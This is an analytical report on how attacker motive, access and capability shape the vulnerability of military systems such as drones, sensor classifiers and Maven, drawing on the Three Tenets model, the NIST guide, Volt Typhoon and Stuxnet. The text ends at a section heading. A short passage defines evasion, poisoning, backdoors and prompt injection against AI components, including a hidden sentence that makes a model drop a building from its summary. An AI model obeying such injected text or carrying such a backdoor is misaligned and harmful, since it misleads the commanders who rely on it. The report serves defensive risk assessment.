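# How attacker motive and opportunity determine the vulnerability of military systems, with and without AI

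## What makes a military system vulnerable

A military system is vulnerable when a particular attacker can reach a weakness in it and has the means to exploit it. Software, sensors, radio links and the habits of operators all have weaknesses. Most never cause harm, because nobody can reach them or because those who can have no reason to exploit them. Engineers, intelligence analysts and criminologists have each developed ways to distinguish these conditions, which apply as much to a radar from the 1970s as to a drone that picks its own targets.

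Unlike the old radar, the drone contains an AI component, a part whose behaviour came from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. To find out whether such a part makes a system more vulnerable, one has to compare the system with its baseline, which is the system that would do the same job against the same attackers without the AI component.

### Where the AI component sits

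Weapon platforms are the vehicles and munitions used in combat, such as aircraft, ships, missiles and drones. In a drone, the AI component usually sits between the camera and the flight controls, where it picks out objects and steers towards them. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that did this in September, though it relied on a map that a human had drawn. The model need not be on the drone. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* says that the most sophisticated models will probably need outside computing power, reached over links that an enemy can jam or exploit, while smaller models can run on board but do less.

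Sensor networks collect images and signals from cameras, radars and satellites and pass them to people who interpret them. The AI component is typically a classifier, a model that assigns an image or signal a label such as "tank" or "truck". Ukraine uses AI in this way against Russian equipment. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports a detection time of 2.2 seconds and also describes AI analysis of drone video. The outlet is Ukrainian, and its figure doesn't measure how often the labels are correct, which matters more to an attacker than speed.

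Command software gathers reports, maps and sensor feeds into one picture and helps officers act on it. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of the American campaign against Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

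Some of that work went through a language model, which learns from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). By then the Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms, and it has since been moving its classified systems to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, as saying that Maven had moved to other models months earlier, and that its users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Beyond targeting, the Pentagon is offering ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff through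 a platform named GenAI.mil (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

Kane and Chaudhry distinguish the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, from generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. This difference also matters for security, because a tester can at least list the inputs that a vehicle classifier will receive, but not everything that 100,000 people will paste into a language model.

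The drone's baseline is a pilot steering by radio, and the classifier's is an analyst watching the video. Maven's is the "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems it replaced, a count that *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) attributes to the Pentagon's AI chief. None of these baselines is safe. For example, an enemy can jam the pilot's radio link.

### The vocabulary of vulnerability

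The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) described a field with no consistent vocabulary and listed three competing uses of "cyberattack" alone. Its example of a locked file cabinet helps to define the terms. An intruder who wants the papers inside must first reach the cabinet, which is much harder if it is on the International Space Station than if it is in an office in Washington. The intruder must then get past the lock.

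Suppose an office holds papers behind a lock that is easy to pick. The lock is a susceptibility, meaning a weakness in a system, whether or not anyone can reach or use it. Access, or opportunity, is a route by which a given attacker can reach the susceptibility, together with the time and conditions to use it. In this example, it is a way into the office. Capability is the skill, knowledge and resources needed to exploit the weakness, such as knowing how to pick locks and owning the picks. Motive is what the attacker expects to gain, weighed against the money, effort and risk involved and against other ways to the same end. An attacker who could get the papers by bribing a secretary has only a weak motive to pick the lock, however valuable the papers are.

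A vulnerability is a susceptibility that a given attacker can both reach and exploit. A bad lock on a cabinet is a vulnerability only with respect to someone who can get into the room and pick it, so the same cabinet may be vulnerable to the night cleaner but not to a foreign intelligence service, or the other way round. The National Research Council, like most writers on computer security, uses the word more broadly and calls the bad lock itself a vulnerability. A system's exposure is the set of vulnerabilities it presents to the attackers it faces. Risk adds motive and consequences. It is the chance that someone tries an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the loss if it does.

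### Attacks on trained models

Some further terms describe attacks on AI components. An evasion attack gives a trained model an input that causes it to err, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but the idea is older than machine learning. The National Research Council gives the example of a password program whose author has made one 40-character password open everything. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. For example, a sentence buried in a captured document might cause the model to leave a certain building out of its summary.

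Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to its internals, but may watch how it responds or practise on a similar model. Much of the evidence on all these attacks comes from researchers and from red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could do.

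A successful test of this kind establishes a susceptibility and shows that the testers had the capability to exploit it, but it may show little about the enemy. A painted pattern is a vulnerability in the field only if an opponent can get it in front of the camera at a workable range and angle, and can design it with the knowledge of the model they actually have.

### The Three Tenets model

The same three conditions appear in a model from US Air Force research. In *Quantitative Metrics and Risk Assessment*, Hughes and Cybenko (2013) proposed three simple conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a vulnerability to exist in a "cyber-physical" system, one in which computers control physical equipment. The conditions are a susceptibility in the system, the attacker's access to it, and the attacker's capability to exploit it. In *Three tenets for secure cyber-physical system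 design and assessment*, Hughes and Cybenko (2014) report that the Air Force Research Laboratory used the approach in its work on secure systems and that a teachable version dates from 2005.

They consider susceptibilities unavoidable, since every design trades secrecy, accuracy and availability against one another, and sort them into familiar kinds of error: software that fails to check its inputs, wrong settings, poor handling of unexpected conditions, and bad design. Access starts with the entry points that ordinary users have, but attackers usually have more, because they also look at maintenance ports, automatic updates and old telephone lines that no user thinks about. Capability depends on how well attackers know the system, what specialised tools they can build, and how much experience they have in reverse engineering.

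The model comes from electronic warfare, the contest of jamming and counter-jamming. In 1978 testers in that field proposed a method called data link vulnerability analysis, with four parts: susceptibility, interceptibility, accessibility and feasibility. For a radio link, these mean roughly whether jamming would disrupt the receiver, whether the enemy can detect the signal, whether the enemy's signal can reach the receiver, and whether the enemy could build and field the jammer. Hughes and Cybenko combined interceptibility and feasibility into capability, reasoning that modern systems use so much commercial technology that attackers can buy it and rehearse their attacks. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, as proof that attackers can rehearse even against specialised equipment.

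That merger suits a commercial router better than a classified model for identifying targets, which an enemy cannot simply buy. How much an opponent can observe of such a model, and whether a similar public model is close enough to practise on, are open questions in each case. For AI components, there is a case for treating interceptibility separately again, much as the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks does.

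Against each condition Hughes and Cybenko set one countermeasure, and these are the tenets of the title.

1. "Focus on what is critical" counters susceptibility. Designers include only the functions that the mission needs, because every extra function brings its own errors and its own ways in.
2. "Move key assets out-of-band" counters access. Designers put the essential data, processes and security controls where the attacker's available routes do not lead, by physical separation, by logical separation or by both.
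3. "Detect, react, adapt" counters capability. The system senses an intrusion and changes in response, so that what an attacker learned yesterday, or on another copy, may no longer hold.

The first tenet is hard to reconcile with the recent use of general-purpose language models. Such a model is nearly the opposite of a part with only the essential functions, since its appeal is that it will attempt almost any task. The third tenet is hard to meet with a classifier that stays fixed after training. An attacker who finds a pattern that fools one copy can expect it to fool every identical copy until someone retrains the model.

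Hughes and Cybenko argue in the same article that vulnerability is a matter of degree, although "necessary and sufficient" suggests that a system is either vulnerable or not. Their best example is a vault door of the class that the US government approves for national security information. It must resist entry that leaves no trace for 20 man-hours, entry that only an inspection would reveal for 30 man-minutes, and plain force for 10 man-minutes. Any such door can eventually be opened. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on how soon a guard comes, so the definition of access should include time.

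### Skill without will, and will without skill

The model leaves out the attacker's motive. This gap is clearest where Hughes and Cybenko appeal to routine activity theory, which the criminologists Cohen and Felson proposed in 1979. The theory holds that a crime occurs when a motivated offender, a suitable target and a lack of guardianship coincide. Hughes and Cybenko match susceptibility to the suitable target, access to the lack of guardianship, and capability to the motivated offender.

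The first two pairings are reasonable, but the third equates motive with capability. A teenager may want to bring down an air-defence network without being able to, while a friendly state's signals agency may have the capability but presumably no motive. The paper also mentions the courtroom trio of "means, motive, and opportunity", where the mismatch is easier to see. Means is capability and opportunity is access, but nothing in the model corresponds to motive.

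The three conditions can therefore be sufficient for a vulnerability but not for an attack. Hughes and Cybenko claim at different points that they are sufficient for each. They get from the first claim to the second by invoking Murphy's Law, that what can go wrong will go wrong, so somebody will exploit a vulnerable system once the circumstances allow. This is a defensible assumption for a weapon designer, because the weapon may serve for decades against opponents nobody can name today, and in a war the enemy will want to defeat it.

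The assumption that every vulnerability will find an attacker is much weaker as a way of setting priorities, because it leaves potential damage as the only reason to fix one vulnerability before another. It also leaves no role for measures that persuade attackers not to try, although the National Research Council points out that these protect a system just as well as defences that stop an intruder. Hughes and Cybenko still rely on motive in the 2013 article when they recommend measuring security by the expected cost of a successful attack, since they reason that an attacker will not start if the cost is high enough.

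The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) has assessors rate a hostile party's capability, intent and targeting on separate scales, each running from very low to very high. Capability covers expertise and resources. Intent ranges from defacing or disrupting a system, with no concern about getting caught, to destroying a core mission from inside the organisation's networks. Targeting ranges from nobody in particular, through a class of valuable organisations, to a persistent focus on one programme, its key employees and its suppliers. A frustrated teenager would score high on intent and low on capability, and a friendly agency the reverse, a difference that a single averaged score could hide.

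The guide also has minor flaws. Its capability scale includes the attacker's "opportunities" along with expertise and resources, which mixes access with capability. Its intent scale measures ambition and concern for secrecy, which are not quite the same as expected gain weighed against effort and risk. And the guide applies to national security systems only where the officials responsible for them approve, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies helped to write it. Still, unlike the Three Tenets, it requires assessors to write down a judgement about motive.

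| Term | Hughes and Cybenko | Electronic-warfare method of 1978 | Routine activity theory, as they map it | NIST guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | Susceptibility | Susceptibility | Suitable target | Vulnerability |
| Access | Accessibility | Accessibility | Lack of guardians | No separate scale; partly in capability |
| Capability | Capability | Interceptibility and feasibility | Motivated offender | Capability |
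| Motive | Absent | Absent | Merged with capability | Intent and targeting |

### Three cases

A flaw that no attacker can reach is a susceptibility, but it does not make a system vulnerable. The National Research Council gives the example of a computer sealed in a metal box, with no wires and no way for information to pass in or out. Its software may be full of errors, yet the computer is perfectly secure, though also useless. Real systems only approach this state. A fighter's avionics are a hard target because they have no direct internet connection, but a patient enough attacker may find another way in. Calling a flaw unreachable is therefore always a judgement about particular attackers and about what the designers have thought of. Bryant (2025) handles this well in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, with the example of a hypothetical drone that accepts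 only encrypted commands and flies home if it stops receiving them. He puts the chance of forcing the link into an unencrypted mode at zero, but he keeps the entry on the list for testing and allows that one could argue for a small number instead.

A flaw can be easy to reach without anyone wanting to exploit it. Suppose the booking system for a base's tennis courts is on the public internet and has a well-known bug. Plenty of people could break into it, so it is a vulnerability with respect to them, and it adds to the base's exposure. The risk is close to nil as long as a break-in gains nobody anything. But motives can change, sometimes overnight, while the bug remains. A break-in may also help an attacker reach other systems. NIST warns that some weaknesses are open only after an attacker has exploited others, and therefore recommends analysing them in sequence. If the booking system shares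 passwords with the supply office, the prospect of getting into the supply office gives an attacker a motive to break into the booking system.

In the last case, the attacker has the motive but lacks the skill. The system is not vulnerable to that attacker, even if it has a flaw the attacker can reach. Pairing capability with the "motivated offender" gives the wrong answer here if read literally, because this attacker is highly motivated but not capable. But a lack of skill is seldom permanent, since a sufficiently motivated attacker can often buy capability. The National Research Council describes a thriving underground market in hacking tools and services, and notes that once a flaw is public, anyone with moderate technical skill can use it until it is repaired. Motive and capability are therefore distinct but not independent, and an assessor who finds strong motive and weak capability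 should expect that finding to go out of date quickly.

### From vulnerability to risk

Risk puts the pieces together as a product:

Risk = (chance that someone tries the attack) × (chance that it succeeds, if tried) × (loss if it succeeds)

Bryant, who writes about cyberattacks on weapon systems, measures the loss as a share of the system's ability to do its mission and calls the result expected mission loss. If a system has a 10% chance of losing 50% of its mission capability, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%. The 10% already combines two of the three factors, the chance that an enemy attacks and the chance that the attack succeeds. It might describe an enemy with a 20% chance of attacking and a 50% chance of succeeding if it does, or one that is certain to attack but has a 10% chance of succeeding. Deterrence could help a good deal in the first case but probably little in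 the second.

Different people have to estimate the different parts of the risk. Bryant leaves the chance of an attempt to intelligence experts and takes the loss from mission specialists or simulation. He estimates the chance of success with his own method, which breaks an attack down into a tree of smaller steps. NIST likewise splits likelihood into the chance that an attacker starts an attack and the chance that harm follows.

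The formula accounts for all three cases. The second factor is zero for the sealed computer, and the first is near zero for the tennis courts. For the unskilled enthusiast, the first factor is high but the second is zero. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero, which reflects the idea that a flaw does harm only when an attacker is both willing and able to exploit it. The main limitation of this simple formula is that the first two factors are not independent, because attackers tend to try what they expect to work.

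Engineers who study whether aircraft survive in combat have long made a similar division. They estimate the probability that a weapon hits the aircraft separately from the probability that a hit destroys it. If the chance of a hit is 20% and the chance that a hit is fatal is 25%, the chance of losing the aircraft to that weapon is 5%. Stealth and flares make a hit less likely, while armour and duplicate flight controls make a hit less likely to be fatal. These engineers call the likelihood of a hit "susceptibility" and the likelihood that a hit is fatal "vulnerability", so their terms do not correspond exactly to those used in computer security.

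Bryant likens a successful cyberattack to a hit. A software system can have protections that limit the damage from a hit, as armour does. A painted pattern that makes a classifier label a tank as a truck is a hit, but the harm to the mission depends on whether a second sensor gives a different result, whether an analyst looks at the picture, and whether anyone has time to act on the doubt. Separate systems can also limit the damage to command software, because a military that runs six or more analysis systems still has several after losing one. Now that Maven has replaced those systems, an attack on it with the same chance of success could deprive commanders of a larger share of what they need, unless they have kept another way of doing the work.

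## Motive: why attackers choose a target and a method

How likely someone is to try an attack depends on what they want and what else they could do to get it. Attackers of military systems have at least six aims. Spies want to read an enemy's messages without being noticed. Others steal designs so they can copy a weapon or learn how to defeat it. Saboteurs prepare to do damage in a later war. In battle, an enemy may want to deceive a system, for instance by making tanks look like trucks, or to stop its owner from using it, as a jammer does. Criminals mostly want money. Each aim calls for different behaviour. For example, secrecy matters much more to a spy, who loses nearly everything if discovered, than to the crew of a jammer.

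### What attackers have gained

Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen doctored IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad, in a Soviet spying operation that the Americans named Project GUNMAN. According to the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), Soviet technicians had replaced a support bar in each typewriter with a lookalike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. This let the Soviets read, in plain text, what American staff typed. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, says that the Americans learned of the operation only from a friendly intelligence service. Even after the tip, about 25 engineers working six days a week and using X-rays took months to find the device.

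Attackers have gained at least as much by stealing designs. The board reports "staggering losses" of design information from the Pentagon and its contractors. Besides the technical plans, the thieves learned how American forces use their systems, including which processes run automatically and which a person controls. That knowledge comes from decades of operations and can't be recreated in a laboratory. The board judges that stealing it shortened the development of countermeasures by years. Its public report doesn't name the weapons, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

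Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, is the main case of sabotage prepared in advance. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. Their report, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, describes footholds at least five years old. In one confirmed case the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

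The attackers gained access that would let them interfere with systems such as water controls or server-room cooling. Most of these networks are civilian, but the armed forces depend on them. Demarest (2024), in *Volt Typhoon hacks likely to inspire copycats, CNMF’s Mahlock says*, notes that attacks on water and food delivery, health care or defence contractors could hamper an American military response.

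Iran-backed hackers, by contrast, have used their access at once. In July 2026 at least 12 US states reported attacks on the controllers of water and wastewater utilities, and operators in several states reportedly lost water pressure and control of their systems. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) also cites an August press report that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. The targets were again civilian, but the attackers plainly aimed to put them out of use.

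### The attacker's decision rule

An attacker who weighs gains against losses will attack if

chance of success × gain > cost + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the probability of retaliation or punishment multiplied by the harm it would do to the attacker. If several methods are worth using, the attacker should choose the one with the highest expected gain after subtracting its cost and expected penalty, even if another method is more likely to work.

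Suppose, using invented figures, that it is worth $10 million to an army to get a convoy past an enemy drone. The drone recognises vehicles with a trained model and reports them to its operator by radio. The army could paint the vehicles with a pattern that fools the model, but this would first require $3 million of research. Or it could jam the drone's radio for $200,000, with a 30% chance that the enemy locates and destroys a $2 million jammer.

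| Method | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost | Expected penalty | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted pattern | 60% | $6.0m | $3.0m | $0 | $3.0m |
| Jamming | 50% | $5.0m | $0.2m | $0.6m | $4.2m |

Attackers choose jamming over the cleverer pattern, even though jamming fails more often. An assessor whose test showed that the pattern works 60% of the time would have found a real vulnerability, but would not have identified the attack that is most likely to happen.

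The research is a one-off cost, so if the pattern keeps working and the paint costs almost nothing, the army does better with the pattern than with jamming once it has two convoys to move ($9 million with the pattern, $8.4 million with jamming). The pattern is also clearly better if the drone's designers let the drone act without its radio link and this cuts the chance of successful jamming to 5%, because jamming then loses $300,000 on average. The army still has the same motive when the cheap method is blocked, so it switches to the next-best method.

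### QuERIES

Real attackers rarely know these numbers, and defenders know them even less well. Before proposing the Three Tenets, Hughes and Cybenko worked with Lawrence Carin of Duke University on a way to estimate some of the numbers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Risk for Investment Efficient Strategies in Cybersecurity* (Carin, Cybenko and Hughes, 2007) describes their method, QuERIES, which measures a system's security by the time and money a successful attack is likely to take. They developed it for Pentagon software and designs whose loss would be catastrophic even if an enemy obtained only one copy.

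Hughes and Cybenko reject a yes-or-no measure of vulnerability because almost every system would fail it. Anybody might guess a password on the first attempt, so asking only whether an attacker can get in doesn't distinguish strong passwords from weak ones, as a useful measure must. Encryption designers already accept that a code can be broken in principle, and they try to make breaking it take too many resources to be worth attempting.

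QuERIES begins with the attacker's alternatives. Suppose that a rival wants some protected software and could either reverse-engineer a copy, meaning take it apart to learn how it works, or develop its own. The rival will reverse-engineer if

P × V − R > V − D

Here V is the value of the software, P the chance that reverse engineering succeeds, R its cost, and D the cost of developing the same software from scratch. If development would cost the rival about as much as the software is worth, the right-hand side is close to zero and reverse engineering pays whenever P × V exceeds R. If newer technology has made development cheap, the rival may not attempt reverse engineering. For the owner, protection isn't worthwhile, even if it works, when it costs more than the rival must spend to obtain the software.

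Estimating P and R is the hard part. The analysts first map the attack as a series of steps, taking into account that attackers often can't tell which protections they have already defeated. Then they run a betting market in which one red team studies the protected software and bets real money on how the steps will go. A second team carries out an attack that settles the bets. Carin, Cybenko and Hughes (2008), in *Cybersecurity Strategies*, compare an ordinary red-team test to a horse race run once, which produces a winner but not the odds. The market is meant to supply those odds. This seems an improvement on a single test, but none of the bettors is the actual enemy, who may have better tools or different ideas about what is worth trying.

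In the worked example, the software is worth $30,000 to the attacker and an hour's work costs $60. Successful attacks tend to succeed early, so an attacker who has not broken in after about 151 hours has probably missed the easy ways in and should stop. This strategy succeeds about a quarter of the time, for an expected benefit of $7,519 and an expected cost of about $7,895, so the attacker roughly breaks even. If the attacker instead fixes the attack's length in advance and never reconsiders, the analysis rules out only plans longer than about 1,300 hours. The same protection can therefore face a week or two of effort from a few people, or several months, depending on how the attacker decides when to stop.

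The example also shows how much the attacker's return depends on motive. If the software were worth $60,000 to the attacker, the same 151 hours would bring in about $15,000 for the same cost. QuERIES sets a design's value to the attacker at what the owner spent to develop it. This is reasonable for a rival who wants to build a copy, but a rival who wants to defeat the weapon in a war might pay many times more. The model also treats an attempt to get the design as certain and has no term for a penalty. Those assumptions fit a laboratory quietly taking apart a stolen copy much better than they fit sabotage.

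### How motive creates opportunity

A determined attacker can spend money and time to raise the chance of success, which we have treated as fixed so far. The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers by how much they can raise it.

| Tier | Typical attacker | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Novices | Use malicious code and methods that others developed |
| II | More experienced attackers | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws |
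| III | Skilled criminals | Find and use unknown malicious code, and steal data to sell |
| IV | Organised, well-funded criminal or state teams | Discover new flaws and develop exploits for them |
| V | States | Plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or supply |
| VI | States that can draw on all their military and intelligence services | Combine hacking with bribery, blackmail and physical access, in many operations at once |

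The important difference between Tiers IV and V is that attackers up to Tier IV look for flaws that already exist, while states in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. In GUNMAN, for example, the typewriters had no suitable flaw, so the Soviets built one and used their control of customs checkpoints to install it. A state can also bribe an employee for access, or work through a criminal group, which then gains capabilities above its own tier.

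Keeping access to a network takes continual work, which attackers would do only for a valuable target. Because passwords change, the Volt Typhoon intruders kept returning for new ones, and in one network they probably copied the database of user accounts from three separate servers over four years. They also have to hide. After the FBI disrupted one of the group's networks of hijacked devices in early 2024, the group relied more on a system that researchers call Silent Train, made up of short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other equipment. The group can build a new chain in under two minutes, and sessions last about four hours on average. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports hundreds of victims, including defence contractors.

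An assessor who lists only today's access routes will therefore underestimate a patient state. The board concedes that Tier VI methods could probably penetrate almost any target given enough time, but they are slow and expensive. Tier VI attackers differ from lower tiers in being able to run many such operations at once. Even the richest attacker has a limited budget, though, and must choose where to direct its effort, and that choice depends on motive.

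### Why motive changes

An attacker's access to a system can be worth far more in war than in peacetime. Cutting off water on Guam today would gain China very little and invite retaliation. In a war over Taiwan, it might delay American forces, and the threat of retaliation would deter China less because the two countries would already be fighting. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes Volt Typhoon's campaign as apparent preparation for such a conflict.

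Direct evidence of motive is rare, but there is some for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese delegation linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) relays the newspaper's account and identifies the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the foreign ministry. The *Journal* article, quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission.

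An admission would make sense if the access is partly meant as a threat. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China wants leverage in peacetime as well as disruption in war, and a threat gives no leverage unless the other side knows about it.

Deterrence works by raising the penalty an attacker expects, with mixed results. The Defense Science Board wrote that intruders into American systems had been "almost never deterred", yet it also relied on deterrence to prevent a catastrophic attack by a Tier V or VI state. These positions can both be right, because the penalty for spying has usually been small, while a state that crippled the American power grid would risk a military response, possibly a nuclear one. The board did not expect deterrence to work on terrorists or lone attackers.

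Ferren and colleagues find that American efforts have not changed China's behaviour, and they recommend putting more pressure on China through sanctions, export controls and more takedowns of its hacking networks. After the 2024 takedown, Volt Typhoon changed its method but kept its aim, which suggests that takedowns have a limited effect.

An attacker may also hold back a working exploit, because using it can reveal it. The decision rule then needs another cost, equal to the chance that the attack exposes the exploit multiplied by the exploit's future value. Suppose an exploit could blind an air-defence network on the first day of a war, and its owner values this at $100 million. Using it now to steal a document worth $5 million, with a 50% chance of exposure, would mean an expected loss of $50 million for a gain of at most $5 million.

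Attackers do seem to save their best exploits. The Defense Science Board says the most capable attackers usually try low-tier exploits first and hide among the mass of ordinary attacks. CISA likewise reports that Volt Typhoon often uses publicly available exploit code, although it is also adept at finding unknown flaws. A lack of serious attacks in peacetime is therefore poor evidence that a system is secure against a major power. On the first day of a war, attackers may no longer have a reason to hold back, and they could use exploits saved for years all at once.

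### New aims against AI components

An AI component may also change what attackers want to do once they are inside a system. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, make this claim in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. Traditionally, they write, intruders wanted to gain access, acquire higher privileges, move through the network and steal data. When the system contains a trained model, intruders can instead manipulate its output. They might slow the model down until its answers arrive too late, flood its users with false alarms, or make it less accurate.

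They add that ordinary hacking is often a more practical way to do this than the mathematical attacks that dominate academic research, if the attacker already has access to the computers. Someone who can edit a model's stored parameters doesn't need to calculate a subtle pattern and get it in front of a camera.

Attackers had similar aims before AI. Aircraft, for example, have long flooded enemy radar with false alarms by dropping chaff, clouds of reflective strips that create false echoes. Smith and Ingram support their survey with academic demonstrations, known software flaws and their own experience, but they do not count how many real attackers have changed their aims.

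The claim is more persuasive if it is about what the attacker gains. An intruder who can reach a target-recognition model could probably also switch it off, but the operators would notice immediately and use something else. A model that misses one tank in five might stay in use for months. Where operators can't easily tell a tampered model from one that is performing poorly in bad weather, an attacker may gain more by degrading the model than by disabling it.

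### Should planners ignore motive?

Some planners would ignore motive and prepare for whatever an opponent can do. Nobody can observe an intention, and governments conceal theirs. Intentions can also change in a week, but redesigning a weapon takes years. Volt Typhoon partly supports this view. In May 2023, Microsoft had only medium confidence in its assessment of the group's purpose, even though some of the footholds were already more than four years old, and the remarks in Geneva were still ambiguous. The Defense Science Board also advised preparing for a large-scale attack on critical infrastructure because the future was uncertain.

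Capability alone rules out very little. It puts the same few states at the top of the list for every system, including friendly states that have no wish to attack. The board considered protecting every system against the most advanced attackers "neither feasible nor affordable". It instead proposed isolating a small part of the force, for example 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, so someone has to choose which 20. In *Statement for the Record* (2026), Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, described the same kind of choice to the Senate. He said that adversaries are running a purposeful campaign rather than launching random attacks, and that his command concentrates its defences on the data paths that matter most to a mission, such as those that carry a call for artillery fire.

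A supporter of the capability view could answer that Stanton's method needs no theory of what the enemy wants, because it ranks systems by the harm their loss would do. That is largely true in wartime, when an enemy gains roughly what the defender loses. It is less true in peacetime, when a contractor's design files may attract more attackers than a command post does.

Motive is also easier to infer than the objection implies. CISA and its partners concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption because of how it behaved: it chose targets of little use to a spy, repeatedly stole passwords, and otherwise did very little inside the networks. A planner who chooses this year's repairs without estimating motive is still making an assumption about it, if only that every capable attacker wants every system equally.

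## Opportunity: how attackers reach conventional military systems

Even a highly motivated attacker needs a way in. Military systems without AI offer many, because nearly everything a modern weapon does, from supplying a pilot with oxygen to intercepting missiles, runs on software. The fullest public account of how easily testers got into such systems is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for the US Congress.

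The Pentagon sorts attackers by their access to a system. An insider has a username, a password and physical access. A near-sider has physical access but no authorisation, like a visitor touring a Navy ship. A remote user has neither. When testers attacked one weapon, it kept out remote users satisfactorily, but not insiders or near-siders.

| Route | What the attacker must have | What blocks it |
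|---|---|---|
| Connected network | A foothold on any linked machine, then passwords or software flaws | Separate networks, encryption, prompt updates |
| Maintenance port or removable media | Something that crosses the gap, and detailed knowledge of the target | Locked ports, scanning, digitally signed software |
| Radio link | An antenna or transmitter within range | Encryption, checks on who is transmitting |
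| Navigation receiver | A false signal stronger than the real one | Encrypted signals, selective antennas, motion sensors |
| Insider or visitor | A willing employee, or a way past the guards | Vetting, limited privileges, monitoring |

### Connected networks

Weapons usually connect to the Pentagon's own networks rather than directly to the internet. They may share those networks with personnel and logistics systems, and they sometimes connect to contractors' networks too. A weapon with no network connection of its own may still depend on an electrical system that has one. Attackers can therefore start with the least protected machine and work towards the weapon. Thieves used the same approach against the retailer Target in 2013. Its payment system had no direct internet connection but shared a network with a system they reached through an air-conditioning contractor.

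Standard defences often fail because of how they are implemented. GAO describes one weapon that limited each user to the functions needed for the job, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Security patches are also hard to install quickly. One programme was supposed to install them within 21 days of release, although fully testing a patch could take months. Testing matters more than it does for an email system, because a faulty update could bring down an aircraft. Some deployed weapons can receive updates only at particular locations, and until they return there, they operate with publicly known flaws.

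Sharing data more widely makes networks a more valuable route for attackers. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of new weapons and runs attacks on military networks during exercises. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns that cloud computing has concentrated the risks of several missions on the same infrastructure, so a local weakness may now affect more than one mission.

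### Maintenance ports and removable media

An air-gapped system has no network link to the outside. It still needs new software, maps and mission data, which somebody has to carry in on a USB stick, a disc or a technician's laptop. An attacker who infects one of these can get malicious code across the gap, but usually cannot control it afterwards. The code has to find its target and act without further instructions, so the attacker must know a great deal about the target beforehand.

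Many weapons contain industrial control systems, the small computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines or fire suppression. Manufacturers designed many of these systems for trusted environments and left out security controls. Pentagon officials told GAO that programme offices may not know which of these systems their weapons contain.

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, although its target, the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran, was not a weapon. The computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks by exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so a user only had to view the stick's contents to infect a machine. The code then searched for Siemens controllers configured like those at Natanz. When it found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators.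 On other machines it did little except spread, which led researchers to discover it in 2010.

Accounts differ on how Stuxnet first got in. The security company Symantec traced the infections it could study to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected contractors and waited for someone to carry the code inside. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped to deliver it. Both accounts could be true, since there were several versions of Stuxnet. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, but they disagree about how far this set back the nuclear programme. The United States and Israel, the presumed attackers, have never officially confirmed their part.

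### Radio and navigation receivers

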